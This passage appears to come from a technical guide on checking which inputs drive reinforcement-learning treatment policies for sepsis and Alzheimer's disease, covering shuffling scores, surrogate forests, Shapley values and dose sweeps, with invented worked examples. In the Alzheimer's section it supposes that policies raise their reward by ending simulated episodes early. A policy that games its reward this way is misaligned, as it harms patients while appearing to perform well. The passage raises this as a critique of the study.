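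The Q-values run from −18 to 18, so even the top score is a small average change. The three highest-ranked inputs all reflect how sick the patient is. We would expect this if the score mostly measured prognosis, because an input that predicts death lowers the Q-value of every treatment. In the invented weekend records, both Q-values fall by 30 points at weekends, so the weekend indicator would score 0.42 × 30 = 12.6 points without ever changing the recommendation.

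Nanayakkara and colleagues observed that the Q-values of the nine treatments lie close together in healthier patients. Shuffling an input in those patients may therefore change all nine values but have little effect on the choice between them. A tester can remove the shared change by subtracting the average of the nine Q-values from each one before measuring the effect of the shuffle. A tester can also measure the gap in Q-value between the best treatment that includes a vasopressor and the best one that doesn't. Mean blood pressure ranks only ninth in the published table, but it might well rank higher on a measure tied to the vasopressor decision, because the policy in the same study recommended vasopressors much more often as mean pressure fell.

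The order of the inputs in the table is also less certain than it looks. The scores for vessel resistance, blood pumped per heartbeat and mean pressure differ by less than 0.003, and the table gives no measure of their spread. The researchers had trained 25 further networks on resampled patients to measure the policy's uncertainty. Ranking the inputs in each of those networks would have shown which inputs keep their rank after retraining.

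They describe shuffling a feature "for each patient", which may mean that they moved values around within one patient's stay. If so, age, gender and weight would score zero whatever their influence, because they are constant within a stay and shuffling them changes nothing. Replacement values should come from other patients, preferably at a similar time since admission. If the policy reads a patient's history, the tester should replace the input's whole series, because a single odd value among 20 normal ones may have little effect.

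### Inputs that move together

Intensive-care records often contain several measurements of the same thing, which distorts the scores. Suppose a policy uses two indicators of low blood pressure, M and S, which are always equal in real patients, and recommends a vasopressor with probability 0.1 + 0.25M + 0.25S. If 20% of patients are low on both, each indicator scores 0.32 × 0.25 = 0.08. A second policy, 0.1 + 0.5M, gives every real patient the same probability as the first, but M scores 0.16 and S scores zero. Both policies depend equally on blood pressure, but the first policy's table splits its importance between two lines, either of which could rank below an input that matters less than blood pressure.

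Shuffling inputs one at a time can also give a score of zero to inputs the policy relies on. Suppose a policy uses only systolic, diastolic and mean pressure, and recommends a vasopressor when at least two of them are low. If the three are always low together, shuffling one never changes a recommendation, because the other two determine the result, so all three score zero.

Shuffling related inputs separately also creates records that no real patient could have. For example, a record can end up with a mean blood pressure above its systolic pressure. In Nanayakkara and colleagues' circulation model, mean pressure is the product of heart rate, blood pumped per heartbeat and vessel resistance, divided by 60. Shuffling mean pressure alone breaks that equation for nearly every patient. The policy has never learned from such records, and offline reinforcement learning is least reliable where it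 has no training data. A large score may therefore reflect arbitrary behaviour on impossible inputs.

Their 25 extra networks suggest a way to detect this, because they disagreed more about unfamiliar patients. For the no-treatment option, their average disagreement was 0.36 in validation patients who died and 0.09 in those who survived. The researchers attributed the difference to the rarity of states near death. A tester with a similar set of networks could compare their disagreement on real and shuffled records. If shuffling an input raises disagreement sharply, much of that input's score probably comes from unreliable outputs on unfamiliar records. A simpler check is to count how many shuffled records break a known rule, such as mean blood pressure lying between diastolic and systolic.

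### Shuffling in groups and among similar patients

Grouped shuffling moves several related inputs together, so each patient receives all of them from the same donor. In the example with three pressures, blood pressure has a flip rate of 32% under grouped shuffling and zero under separate shuffles. For a sepsis policy, natural groups include the blood pressures, the kidney measurements (urea, creatinine, urine output) and the oxygen measurements. The clinicians who write the expectation sheet can define the groups at the same time, before anyone has seen a score.

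Summary scores span several groups. SOFA draws on blood pressure, kidneys, lungs, liver, clotting and consciousness, so if the tester shuffles the kidney group but not SOFA, the score still contains information about the patient's own kidneys. The tester can recalculate it from the shuffled values, as in a directional test that edits linked measurements together. Large groups tend to score higher than small ones because they hold more information, and a group's score doesn't show which member the policy uses. Shuffling by group also still breaks the links between groups. For example, a patient with healthy kidneys can receive the blood pressure of someone in deep shock.

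Conditional shuffling deals with those links by exchanging values only among similar patients. The tester might sort patients into bands by SOFA, vasopressor dose and ventilator use, and shuffle lactate within each band. The new records are more plausible, but the score now measures only how much the policy responds to the part of lactate that the other inputs don't predict.

In the invented policy's example, suppose lactate is raised in 90% of patients with low MAP and 40% of the others, which still makes 50% overall. The ordinary scores stay the same. But if the tester shuffles M only among patients with the same lactate status, M's score falls from 0.179 to 0.151. Shuffling lactate only among patients with the same MAP status lowers its score from 0.050 to 0.042. If two inputs always agree, both scores fall to zero, because patients who match on one input also match on the other, so shuffling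 changes nothing.

The more inputs the tester matches on, the fewer donors each patient has, and with over 40 inputs almost no two patients are alike. Matching on three or four clinically chosen inputs is a reasonable compromise. The report should give the size of the bands and the share of patients whose value actually changed. If the grouped and conditional scores are both high, the input has its own influence. If the grouped score is high but the conditional scores are low, the policy uses the information the inputs share, and it is hard to tell from the data which measurement that information comes from.

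### Shuffling a model of the policy

Some studies instead train a surrogate model, often a random forest (a large collection of decision trees that vote), to predict the policy's action from the patient's inputs, and then measure which inputs the surrogate relies on. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used a random forest in this way and concluded that the policy relied mainly on "sensible clinical and biological parameters". In the main text, they don't name these parameters, report the forest's accuracy or specify how they measured importance. The choice of measure matters because random forests have a built-in importance score that involves no shuffling and tends to favour inputs with many distinct values.

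Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, ranked the inputs for both clinicians and a policy. They used 25,370 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV and a reward based on a language model's ratings of discharge summaries. For each drug, they trained one forest to predict the clinicians' dose level and another to predict the policy's, then shuffled the forests' inputs. Urine output, SOFA and time since sepsis onset were among the top inputs for both.

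A surrogate makes sense for the clinicians because nobody can ask them what they would have done with a different lactate. The policy is a program, so anyone with access can rerun it with different inputs. Using forests for both makes the comparison more even, but it adds several ways for the policy's ranking to be wrong.

A forest trained on recommended actions can't detect influences that don't change the action. In the invented policy, the rule "vasopressor if MAP is low" reproduces every recommendation, so a perfect surrogate gives lactate and the weekend no importance. The forest also can't distinguish between policies that agree on all real patients. The policies 0.1 + 0.5M and 0.1 + 0.25M + 0.25S, and a policy that used S alone, would all produce identical training data. Even if the forest's predictions are perfect, the indicator it uses depends on how it was built.

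Poor imitation makes this worse, and it can be hard to notice when the policy recommends some actions much more often than others. In the American hospitals where Komorowski and colleagues tested their policy, it would have given vasopressors 30% of the time. A surrogate that always predicted "no vasopressor" would agree with the policy 70% of the time without using any inputs. A surrogate that also correctly predicted half of the vasopressor recommendations would agree 85% of the time, but its ranking would reveal little about the half it missed, which could easily be the unusual patients a tester most wants to understand.

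Like the flip rate, accuracy also has the weakness of counting every change of level equally. The boundary between Tan and colleagues' two lowest non-zero fluid levels is about 50 mL over four hours, so urine output could rank high by helping to distinguish 40 mL from 60 mL, doses that clinicians would consider equivalent.

Anyone who publishes a surrogate's ranking should report its fidelity, meaning how closely it imitates the policy, on patients it did not train on. Useful figures are:

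- its agreement with the policy, next to the agreement from always predicting the commonest action
- the share of each action that it reproduces, and the average of those shares (balanced accuracy), which is 50% for the surrogate that never predicts a vasopressor and 75% for the one that catches half
- the average size of its errors in dose levels
- the same figures for important subgroups, such as patients with low MAP
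- its agreement with the policy on shuffled records, since the importance scores come from those.

Tan and colleagues report no accuracy for their forests, so it is hard to say how much their policy ranking reveals. The last figure on the list also raises a question about the whole approach, because calculating it requires running the policy itself on shuffled records, and that run already provides the direct ranking.

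### The same ranking for opposite policies

Tan and colleagues take their ranking as support for the policy's clinical plausibility and suggest that meaningful physiological signals guide it, not spurious correlations. A ranking can't support that much. Consider a second invented policy:

p = 0.8 − 0.5M − 0.1L − 0.2MW

With the same cut-off of 0.5, it recommends a vasopressor for every patient with normal MAP and for none with low MAP. The scores are still 0.179, 0.050 and 0.017, and the flip rates are also unchanged, because the calculation ignores signs. Blood pressure therefore still ranks first, even though the policy responds to it in the wrong direction. Nanayakkara and colleagues could describe the direction of their policy's response only because they had separately plotted how often it recommended vasopressors at each blood pressure.

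Even when the direction is right, the policy may be using an input for the wrong reason. Time since sepsis onset should influence fluids, but clinicians tend to give more early on, and time would also rank highly for a policy that copied this pattern regardless of the patient. Urine output may show that the kidneys need more blood flow, or it may be a proxy for fluid already given, which Tan and colleagues did not include as an input. Agreement with the clinicians' ranking doesn't rule out these problems, because the policy learned from those clinicians' records with a method that discourages unfamiliar actions.

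The largest recent study of a single-drug policy, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), measured input importance with Shapley values rather than by shuffling. It trained a policy to decide each hour whether to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients already on norepinephrine, and reported input importance only for the moments when the policy recommended starting the drug. According to *OVISS*, a summary on The Bottom Line, a website that reviews intensive-care research, the leading inputs were time since shock onset, SOFA, norepinephrine dose and lactate. MAP is not among these four, possibly because clinicians adjust norepinephrine to hold MAP near its target, which makes the dose a better indicator of shock severity than the pressure.

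SOFA ranks near the top in all three studies that name their leading inputs, but it also played some part in each study's reward. Nanayakkara and colleagues penalised increases in SOFA, Kalimouttou and colleagues rewarded decreases, and Tan and colleagues gave the language model each patient's initial SOFA score as context for its ratings. As with lactate in Raghu and colleagues' reward, this may account for part of SOFA's influence, so its high rankings are not independent confirmation that it should guide treatment.

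A ranking is most useful when the tester compares it with the expectation sheet. A high score for gender or readmission calls for an invariance test, and a high score for a known-direction input calls for a directional test. If the whole blood-pressure group scores close to zero even among patients with low MAP, the policy barely responds to blood pressure in either direction and has already failed the sheet's expectation for MAP.

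## Dividing one recommendation among the inputs with Shapley values

A permutation ranking describes how a policy behaves over a whole group of patients. A doctor looking at one recommendation usually has a narrower question, such as why the policy gave this patient a probability of 0.9 when the average patient gets 0.26. Shapley values divide that difference among the patient's inputs. Kalimouttou and colleagues used them to rank the inputs of their vasopressin policy. The popular software package SHAP estimates them for almost any model.

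Lloyd Shapley proposed the method in 1953 to divide the result of a joint effort among its contributors. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates it with a parliament of 100 members, where two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds two. Any two parties can pass a law together and none can pass one alone, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, whatever its size. When the method is used to explain a policy, the inputs replace the parties and the policy's output replaces the vote.

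### Revealing the inputs one at a time

Suppose a tester knows nothing about a patient and so expects the policy's average output. The tester then reveals the patient's inputs one by one and notes how much the expected output changes each time. The change from revealing an input can depend on which inputs the tester already knows, so the input's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders.

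As a formula, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C and i) − v(C) ]

where n is the number of inputs, v(C) is the expected output when the tester knows only the inputs in the set C, and the sum runs over every set C that leaves out i. The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in C come before i.

Shapley proved that only this formula meets four conditions:

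- efficiency: the contributions add up to the difference between the patient's output and the average output
- symmetry: two inputs that always cause the same change get the same credit
- nullity: an input that never changes the expected output gets zero
- linearity: if a policy is a weighted mix of two others, its contributions are the same mix of theirs.

Nullity matters most for testing. Dividing the difference equally among all the inputs would meet the other three conditions, but it would credit inputs that the policy ignores.

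The invented policy, p = 0.1 + 0.5M + 0.1L + 0.2MW, is small enough to show every order. For a patient with low MAP and raised lactate whose record dates from a weekend, M, L and W are all 1, and the policy gives a probability of 0.900. The average over all patients is 0.262.

| Order of revealing | Change from M | Change from L | Change from W |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, L, W | 0.448 | 0.050 | 0.140 |
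| M, W, L | 0.448 | 0.050 | 0.140 |
| L, M, W | 0.448 | 0.050 | 0.140 |
| L, W, M | 0.560 | 0.050 | 0.028 |
| W, M, L | 0.560 | 0.050 | 0.028 |
| W, L, M | 0.560 | 0.050 | 0.028 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.504 | 0.050 | 0.084 |

When the tester knows that MAP is low, learning that it is a weekend raises the chance of the extra 0.2 from 30% to 100%, which adds 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.140. When MAP is unknown, the weekend matters only in the 20% of cases where MAP turns out to be low, so it adds a fifth as much, or 0.028. The three averages add up to 0.638, the difference between 0.900 and 0.262.

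### Why the weekend overtakes lactate

For this patient the weekend indicator contributes more than lactate, although shuffling ranked it last over all patients, with 0.017 against lactate's 0.050. Both results are correct. Lactate contributes 0.05 in one direction or the other in every patient, whereas the weekend indicator's contribution depends heavily on the patient:

| MAP | Record | Share of patients | Contribution of W |
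|---|---|---|---|
| below 65 | weekend | 6% | +0.084 |
| below 65 | weekday | 14% | −0.036 |
| 65 or above | weekend | 24% | +0.014 |
| 65 or above | weekday | 56% | −0.006 |

It exceeds lactate's 0.05 only in the top row. Its contribution over all four rows averages 0.017 in absolute value, the same as its shuffling score. The averages for M and L also match their shuffling scores. The match is this exact only in simple examples with independent yes-or-no inputs, but it shows that Shapley values, which describe one patient, don't contradict shuffling scores, which describe the group.

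If the tester keeps the signs, the four rows average to zero. Beechey and colleagues prove that this happens for any policy when the tester averages over the same patients that define the average output, because the contributions are deviations from that average. Published rankings therefore usually average the sizes of the contributions, which loses their direction. The tester can recover the direction by plotting each patient's contribution against the value of the input.

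The table also shows that a Shapley value doesn't predict the effect of changing an input. In patients with normal MAP, switching the day has no effect on the output, yet the weekend gets a credit of 0.014. That credit comes from the orders in which the tester reveals the day before the MAP. In the patient with low MAP, changing the record to a weekday would lower the probability by 0.2, more than twice the credit of 0.084. Part of the gap arises because the Shapley value compares a weekend with an average day instead of a weekday, and the rest because half the credit for an effect that requires both inputs goes to M.

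If the tester applies Shapley values to the final recommendation, they miss any influence that doesn't change it, as the flip rate does. The policy recommends a vasopressor exactly when MAP is low, so M gets the whole difference between this patient's recommendation (1) and the average (0.2), and the weekend gets zero.

### Choosing what replaces a hidden input

To calculate v(C), the tester needs the policy's output when some inputs are hidden, but the policy can't run without a value for every input. The usual solution is to fill in the hidden inputs with other patients' values, run the policy many times and average the outputs. Training a new policy on fewer inputs would explain the new policy instead of the one being tested. Replacing the hidden inputs with a special "unknown" code doesn't work either, because the output isn't meaningful if the code never appeared in the policy's training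 data.

Those values can come from all patients or only from patients who resemble this one on the inputs already revealed. The two choices give the same answer for the invented policy because its inputs are independent. Real inputs depend on one another, so the second choice can give credit to an input that the policy never uses.

Suppose a policy recommends a vasopressor with probability 0.1 + 0.5M, where M is 1 if the patient has low MAP and 0 otherwise. The policy has no term for readmission. A quarter of patients are readmissions, and half of these have low MAP, compared with 10% of the other patients, so 20% of all patients have low MAP. The average probability is therefore 0.2. A readmitted patient with low MAP gets a probability of 0.6, and Shapley values divide the difference of 0.4 among the inputs.

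| Replacement values from | Contribution of MAP | Contribution of readmission |
|---|---|---|
| all patients | 0.400 | 0 |
| similar patients | 0.325 | 0.075 |

With similar patients, revealing the readmission first raises the expected probability from 0.2 to 0.35, because half of readmitted patients have low MAP. Revealing it after MAP adds nothing, so its average contribution is 0.075. That figure correctly describes how much the readmission helps someone guess the policy's output, but a tester who took it as evidence that the policy depends on the readmission would report a fault that the policy doesn't have.

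Beechey and colleagues acknowledge this effect but still prefer to draw replacement values from similar patients, partly because values drawn from all patients can produce impossible records, as shuffling does. They also argue that neural networks tend to use every available input at least slightly, so a guarantee of zero credit for unused inputs rarely applies. This argument is less convincing for an input test, where the size of the dependence matters. If a network gave readmission a tiny weight, replacement from all patients would give it a tiny credit, while replacement from similar patients could still give it about 0.075.

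A test of invariance should therefore draw replacement values from all patients and replace related measurements together, as in grouped shuffling. Drawing values from similar patients also requires a statistical model of which values occur together, because close matches are rare. Errors in that model would affect the calculated contributions.

The credit each input gets depends on which patients count as "all patients." If the tester compares the weekend patient only with others who have low MAP, the average output is 0.71, MAP gets no credit, lactate gets 0.05 and the weekend gets 0.14. This comparison may be closer to what a doctor treating shock wants to know. Beechey and colleagues define the comparison group as the states that a program visits when it follows its own policy. An untried clinical policy hasn't visited any states, so the tester has to use patients whom doctors treated,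 and should report which ones.

### Probabilities, value estimates and outcomes

The tester also has to decide which output to divide. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, showed that researchers who had applied the method to value estimates were not explaining what their programs did. Their 2025 paper separates three possible targets:

- behaviour: the action, or the probability of each action
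- prediction: an estimate of the future return, such as a Q-value
- outcome: the return that the policy actually earns.

Their clearest example is a two-by-two grid with a goal above the top row. Each move subtracts 1 point and reaching the goal adds 10. The policy always moves north, which is the best move from every square. The inputs are the horizontal position x and the vertical position y. Neither affects what the policy does, so neither should get any credit for its behaviour.

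The Q-value of moving north is 9 in the top row and 8 in the bottom row, or 8.5 on average. For a square in the bottom row, revealing y lowers the expected Q-value by 0.5 whether or not x is already known, so the Shapley value of y is −0.5. This value reflects the square's distance from the goal, not the choice of move.

The same thing happens in the invented hospital records, where both treatments' Q-values fall by 30 points at weekends. On a Saturday, each Q-value is 21 points below its average, so the weekend gets a contribution of −21 for each treatment. Because Shapley values are linear, the weekend contributes zero to the gap between the two Q-values. A tester who has only Q-values should therefore divide that gap rather than the Q-value of either treatment.

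Attributing value estimates can also hide an input's influence on the action. In noughts and crosses, a program that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its estimated return is zero in every position. Every square therefore gets a Shapley value of zero, even when two of the opponent's marks force the program to block a winning line.

An input can also change what a policy does without changing the outcome. Beechey and colleagues describe a self-driving car at a junction where both roads to the destination are equally long. The road sign determines which way the car turns but not how far it travels. To attribute an outcome to the inputs, they let the policy act on partial information in the state being explained and on full information everywhere else, and measure the return. A tester can't do this with patients, and would need either a trustworthy simulator or value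 estimates from recorded care, which are unreliable.

An input test needs the behaviour target because it checks what the policy recommends for a given record, not whether the recommendation helps the patient.

When a sepsis policy has 25 possible treatments, a tester should attribute the probability of dangerous alternatives, such as no vasopressor for a patient in shock, as well as the probability of the chosen treatment. In one square of another grid from the 2023 paper, x raised the probability of the best move more than y did, but it also raised the probability of the worst move, so the two inputs contributed equally to the outcome. Attributing the expected dose of each drug may be simpler. The number that identifies an action is not a suitable target, because the average of action 3 and action 21 has no clinical meaning.

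### Estimating the values for many inputs

The exact calculation covers every possible set of known inputs. Three inputs make 8 sets, but 47 inputs make about 140 trillion, and each needs an average over many patients. Testers therefore estimate the values by sampling. For replacement from all patients, the steps are:

1. Pick a random order of the inputs and a random donor from the comparison group.
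2. Start with the donor's record and run the policy.
3. Replace the donor's values with the patient's own, one at a time in the chosen order, and run the policy after each replacement.
4. Record each change in output as one sample of that input's contribution.
5. Repeat with new orders and donors, and average the samples.

With 47 inputs, one pass takes 48 runs of the policy, so 1,000 passes take 48,000 runs, which is a small computation for most policies. In the worked example, the standard error of the weekend's contribution of 0.084 is about 0.01 after 100 passes and 0.003 after 1,000. A report should give these standard errors, because inputs with similar contributions can easily swap ranks from one estimate to the next.

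In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) proposed training neural networks to estimate the Shapley values instead. One network learns to predict the policy's output when some inputs are hidden. A second network uses those predictions to learn how much each input contributes. After training, the second network can estimate these contributions for any state in a single step. Beechey and Şimşek also found a way to skip the first network by using one sampled state in place of each prediction, which roughly halved the training time in their test.

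They could check the results against exact values only in small problems. Their main test was a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 inputs and 53 states, where the mean squared error fell below 0.01. For a probability, a mean squared error of 0.01 means a typical error of 0.1, which is more than the weekend's contribution in the worked example, so a tester would need a mean squared error well below 0.01. In larger versions of the game, with up to 36 inputs, training converged reliably, but nobody could calculate the exact values for comparison.

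The estimates were also less accurate when the networks learned from data that other policies had generated, even after a correction, and hospital records are always data of this kind. Beechey and Şimşek leave continuous measurements, which make up most of a sepsis policy's inputs, as an open problem. They avoided plain sampling mainly because it has to start again for every new state and every change to the policy. A tester who wants to explain a few hundred recommendations from a finished policy can accept repeating the sampling for each one.

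For policies built from neural networks, gradients are an alternative that takes less computation than Shapley values. The gradient of an output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes when the input changes slightly, and software can calculate it for all the inputs in one step. The tester has to rescale the results, since 1 mmHg of blood pressure and 1 mmol/L of lactate are very different changes. A gradient can also miss a threshold just beyond the patient's current value, and for a greedy recommendation it is zero almost everywhere. Beechey and colleagues write that some gradient methods give different explanations for two models with identical outputs. Gradients are useful for quickly finding inputs to examine, but a small gradient doesn't show that an input is unimportant.

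### A surprising result for Alzheimer's disease

In *ALPACA*, Brady and Yeh (2026) used Shapley values to check whether their treatment policies relied on sensible signals. They first built a simulator of Alzheimer's disease from the records of 1,905 people in a long-running American study. In it, a neural network uses a patient's earlier visits and current drugs to predict memory scores, brain volumes and other measurements at the next visit. Every six simulated months, for up to 11 years, a policy chooses any combination of 16 drug classes or no medication. The reward is proportional to the change in a memory score.

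Brady and Yeh trained four policies with different learning algorithms and ran each on 1,000 simulated patients. The best policy averaged a total reward of 3.38 and the worst −7.25. A model that imitated the clinicians' prescriptions scored −13.72, and giving no medication scored −17.81.

They then used SHAP to attribute two choices, "no medication" and "Alzheimer's treatment", and combined the results from the four policies. Most of the patterns were what a doctor might expect. Better memory and larger brain volumes favoured no medication, while enlarged ventricles, a sign of brain shrinkage, favoured treatment. Female patients were somewhat more likely to receive treatment, which the researchers linked to the greater burden of the disease in women. That explains why more women might need treatment overall, but not why a woman should be more likely to get it than a man with the same measurements.

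Higher levels of tau, a protein that accumulates in the brain as the disease advances, lowered the tendency to treat and raised the tendency to give no medication. Brady and Yeh concede that this may look counterintuitive, but suggest that the policies had learned a "treatment window", meaning that drugs help while the disease is still modifiable and do less once tau is high.

The researchers had not predicted this. Their introduction says that the timing of treatment affects its benefit, but not how tau should affect the choice. They proposed the explanation after seeing the result, so the result can't count as a successful test of it.

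The explanation might still be true, but the evidence for it is weak. Brady and Yeh cite a trial of donanemab, an antibody that removes the protein amyloid from the brain, but the "Alzheimer's treatment" in their simulator consists of donepezil, memantine and Exelon (a brand of rivastigmine), older drugs that relieve symptoms by other means. Doctors use memantine mainly in moderate to severe disease rather than early on. The other attributions also fit the explanation poorly, since the policies favoured treatment when memory was worse and the ventricles larger, both signs of advanced disease. Poor memory could show a need for treatment while high tau shows that it won't work, but Brady and Yeh don't test that distinction.

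Several faults could produce the same pattern.

- **Confounding by indication.** In the original records, people with more advanced disease were probably more likely to take Alzheimer's drugs and also declined faster. The simulator may have learned that the drugs do little for them, or even harm them.
- **Missing measurements.** The researchers filled in missing tau values with estimates based on other variables, so some of tau's apparent influence may belong to those variables.
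- **Unrealistic replacement records.** Brady and Yeh don't say which patients supplied the replacement values. Beechey and colleagues noted in 2023 that SHAP treated inputs as independent. If it did so here, many of the records would have combined high tau with well-preserved memory and brain volume.
- **Early endings.** The simulator stops with a reward of zero when any measurement moves too far from its average in the training data. A patient whose memory is declining usually earns a negative reward at each step, so a policy can raise its total by pushing that patient out of range.

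There is some indirect evidence that episodes ended early. Dividing each policy's total reward by its reward per step gives a rough average length of 12 or 13 steps for the best policy, compared with about 19 for no medication. This estimate relies on rounded averages and doesn't show that tau was involved, but it casts doubt on the paper's conclusion that its attributions point to meaningful learning and not to exploitation of the reward.

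Researchers can find a plausible explanation even for incorrect Shapley values. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues reported that a simulated taxi's vertical position contributed more to its performance than its horizontal position, and gave a sensible reason. In 2025, they disclosed that they had accidentally swapped the two contributions.

An expectation sheet would list tau among the inputs that should matter in an unknown direction, but the simulator allows a direct check of the treatment-window explanation. Brady and Yeh could simulate pairs of identical patients, some pairs with low tau and others with high tau, give the Alzheimer's drugs to one patient in each pair, and compare the change in memory. If the drugs help less at high tau, the policies have learned how the drugs work in the simulator, and the remaining question is whether they work the same way in real patients. If the drugs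 help just as much at high tau, the policies are withholding a useful treatment.

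## Changing an input and checking the direction of the response

A directional test shows whether a policy gives more or less vasopressor as blood pressure falls, which an importance score can't show because it has no sign. The test works best as a sweep, a series of changes to one input in a patient's record. The expected direction comes from the expectation sheet, so that nobody has to explain a surprising response afterwards, as happened with tau in the Alzheimer's policies.

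### Running a sweep

1. Choose real patients who meet the conditions on the expectation sheet. For MAP, these are patients who have already had their initial fluid.
2. Choose a range of values that such patients really have, and divide it into steps large enough to matter clinically.
3. At each step, change the input, recalculate any other input that depends on it, and keep the rest as recorded.
4. Run the policy and save the recommended dose of each drug.
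5. Count the wrong-way steps, where the dose moves against the expected direction by more than a tolerance fixed in advance.

Suppose a tester lowers one patient's MAP from 75 to 50 mmHg and an invented policy recommends these vasopressor doses:

| MAP (mmHg) | Recommended dose (µg/kg/min) | Change from previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | |
| 70 | 0 | 0 |
| 65 | 0.05 | +0.05 |
| 60 | 0.10 | +0.05 |
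| 55 | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| 50 | 0.05 | −0.15 |

One of the five steps (20%) goes the wrong way. That rate understates the problem, because this step is the largest change in the sweep and cuts the dose by three quarters when the patient is sickest. By Sun and Tang's boundaries, the recommendation drops from level 3 to level 1.

A test with only two values could easily miss the fault. The expectation sheet's entry for MAP compares 70 with 55, and the dose rises from 0 to 0.20 between them. The dose still rises slightly when MAP drops from 75 to 50.

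The flat step from 75 to 70 is fine because the patient is still above the guideline's target of 65. A flat step below 65 would be a missing response, and the tester should count those separately. Otherwise a policy that never recommends a vasopressor would have no wrong-way steps and get a perfect score.

For a group of patients, the overall percentage of wrong-way steps doesn't show where the errors occur, how many patients they affect, or how large they are. If 100 patients all had the sweep above, only 20% of their steps would go the wrong way, but the policy would remove most of every patient's dose as MAP fell from 55 to 50 mmHg. A report should give the rate of wrong-way steps for each MAP range, the share of patients with at least one, and the largest drop in dose.

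The tester also has to choose the right input to vary. *Leveraging transformer-based artificial intelligence for enhanced anesthetic decision-making in orthopedic surgery* (2026) presents a smooth curve for an anaesthesia policy that takes a treatment target as one of its inputs. As the researchers made the target stricter, the estimated burden of low blood pressure fell steadily and then levelled off. This shows that the policy responds to its target, but not whether it changes a drug dose correctly when a patient's blood pressure changes.

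### Lessons from tests of risk predictions

Software engineers use a similar method, metamorphic testing, for programs whose individual outputs nobody can check. Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, applied it to models that predict a patient's risk. If a change to record x should raise the risk, the altered record x′ passes when

f(x′) ≥ f(x) − ε

where f is the predicted risk and ε is the tolerance, which they set at 0.01. They drew up 12 such expectations for intensive care, most of them from clinical guidelines, but first tried the method on a small heart disease dataset of 303 patients, with 61 held back for testing.

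Their three models ranked patients well, with AUROCs between 0.849 and 0.900. The AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient with the disease than to one without it. But when the researchers increased ST depression, a change on the heart tracing that can indicate poor blood supply, the predicted risk fell in 77% to 87% of patients.

The tolerance made one of these results look better than it was. A logistic regression gives each input a fixed weight, so if more ST depression lowers the risk for one patient, it does so for all patients. The test counted a fall in risk for only 86.9% of them because the risk for the others fell by less than 0.01. A tester should also report the direction without a tolerance.

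Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had learned directions that conflict with clinical knowledge, but the cause may have been reversed labels in their copy of the dataset. They report heart disease in 54.5% of patients, whereas about 54% of patients in the original version did not have it. Models trained on reversed labels would still rank patients well against those labels, but would respond backwards to many inputs. If the labels were reversed, the directional test exposed a data error that the AUROC couldn't detect.

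The experiment with a planted fault is less persuasive. The researchers reversed the sign of every blood pressure in the training and test data and retrained the models. The AUROC changed by at most 0.007, while the violation rate for blood pressure fell to zero from between 31% and 67%. The rate fell because their plausibility filter rejected all 61 records, so nothing was tested, as the researchers point out. Also, a model trained and run on reversed values can make the same predictions as the original, so there may have been little wrong behaviour to find. It therefore helps to print the number of records tested next to every violation rate.

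A tester can't simply copy expectations from a risk model to a treatment policy. For example, one of Wu and colleagues' 12 expectations is that predicted mortality should not fall when a patient is ten years older. On the expectation sheet for a sepsis policy, however, age is in the unknown-direction group.

### Keeping the edited patient possible

Mean arterial pressure (MAP) is roughly the diastolic pressure plus a third of the difference between systolic and diastolic. A patient with a pressure of 105/60 has a MAP of about 60 + 45/3, or 75. If the tester changes the MAP to 50 and leaves the other two pressures alone, no real patient could have that combination, and the policy may barely respond because two of its three blood pressure inputs still look normal.

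The simplest solution is to scale all three pressures together. Two other common inputs then need recalculating. The shock index is heart rate divided by systolic pressure. SOFA gives one point for circulation when MAP is below 70, and two to four points when the patient is on drugs that support blood pressure. For a patient with a heart rate of 105 and no vasopressor, the complete edit is:

| MAP | Systolic/diastolic | Shock index | SOFA points for circulation |
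|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 105/60 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 70 | 98/56 | 1.07 | 0 |
| 65 | 91/52 | 1.15 | 1 |
| 60 | 84/48 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 55 | 77/44 | 1.36 | 1 |
| 50 | 70/40 | 1.50 | 1 |

*A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the circulation points also depend on treatment. If this patient were already on norepinephrine, the points would therefore be the same in every row. The tester should calculate them from the dose the patient was already receiving, because using the dose the policy has just recommended would make the policy's input depend on its own output.

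The total SOFA score is a poor input to vary directly, because the same rise can have causes that call for different treatment. An increase from 8 to 12 could come from a failing liver and poor clotting or from starting a high dose of norepinephrine. It is better to change the measurements for one organ and recalculate the total.

Other inputs only tend to change together. Several hours of low pressure usually raise lactate and reduce urine output, but a patient can have a MAP of 55 and a normal lactate. A sweep that lowers pressure and keeps lactate fixed measures the policy's response to pressure alone, while one that also raises lactate measures its response to worsening shock. Wu and colleagues' list includes a similar combined change, in which heart rate rises as systolic pressure falls. Running both sweeps is useful because a policy that gives more vasopressor only when lactate also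 rises is probably relying on lactate.

Sweeps can also start from sick patients and move towards health. *Vital Trace* (2026) tests risk predictions with four recovery edits, including setting MAP to 75 if it is below 65, and capping a rising lactate at 2.0 while changing its recorded trend to stable. Its score is the share of valid checks in which the predicted risk falls. An upward sweep on a treatment policy would start with patients whose MAP really was 50. The record with the lowest pressure would then have the lactate and urine output of someone in shock, whereas in a downward sweep it is the most artificial record. If the dose is lower at a MAP of 50 than at 55 in both sweeps, unrealistic editing is less likely to explain the difference.

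### Policies that use clusters or histories

During a sweep, a policy that assigns patients to clusters recommends the same dose several times and then jumps to a different one. The AI Clinician uses 750 clusters, and the policy in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) uses 200.

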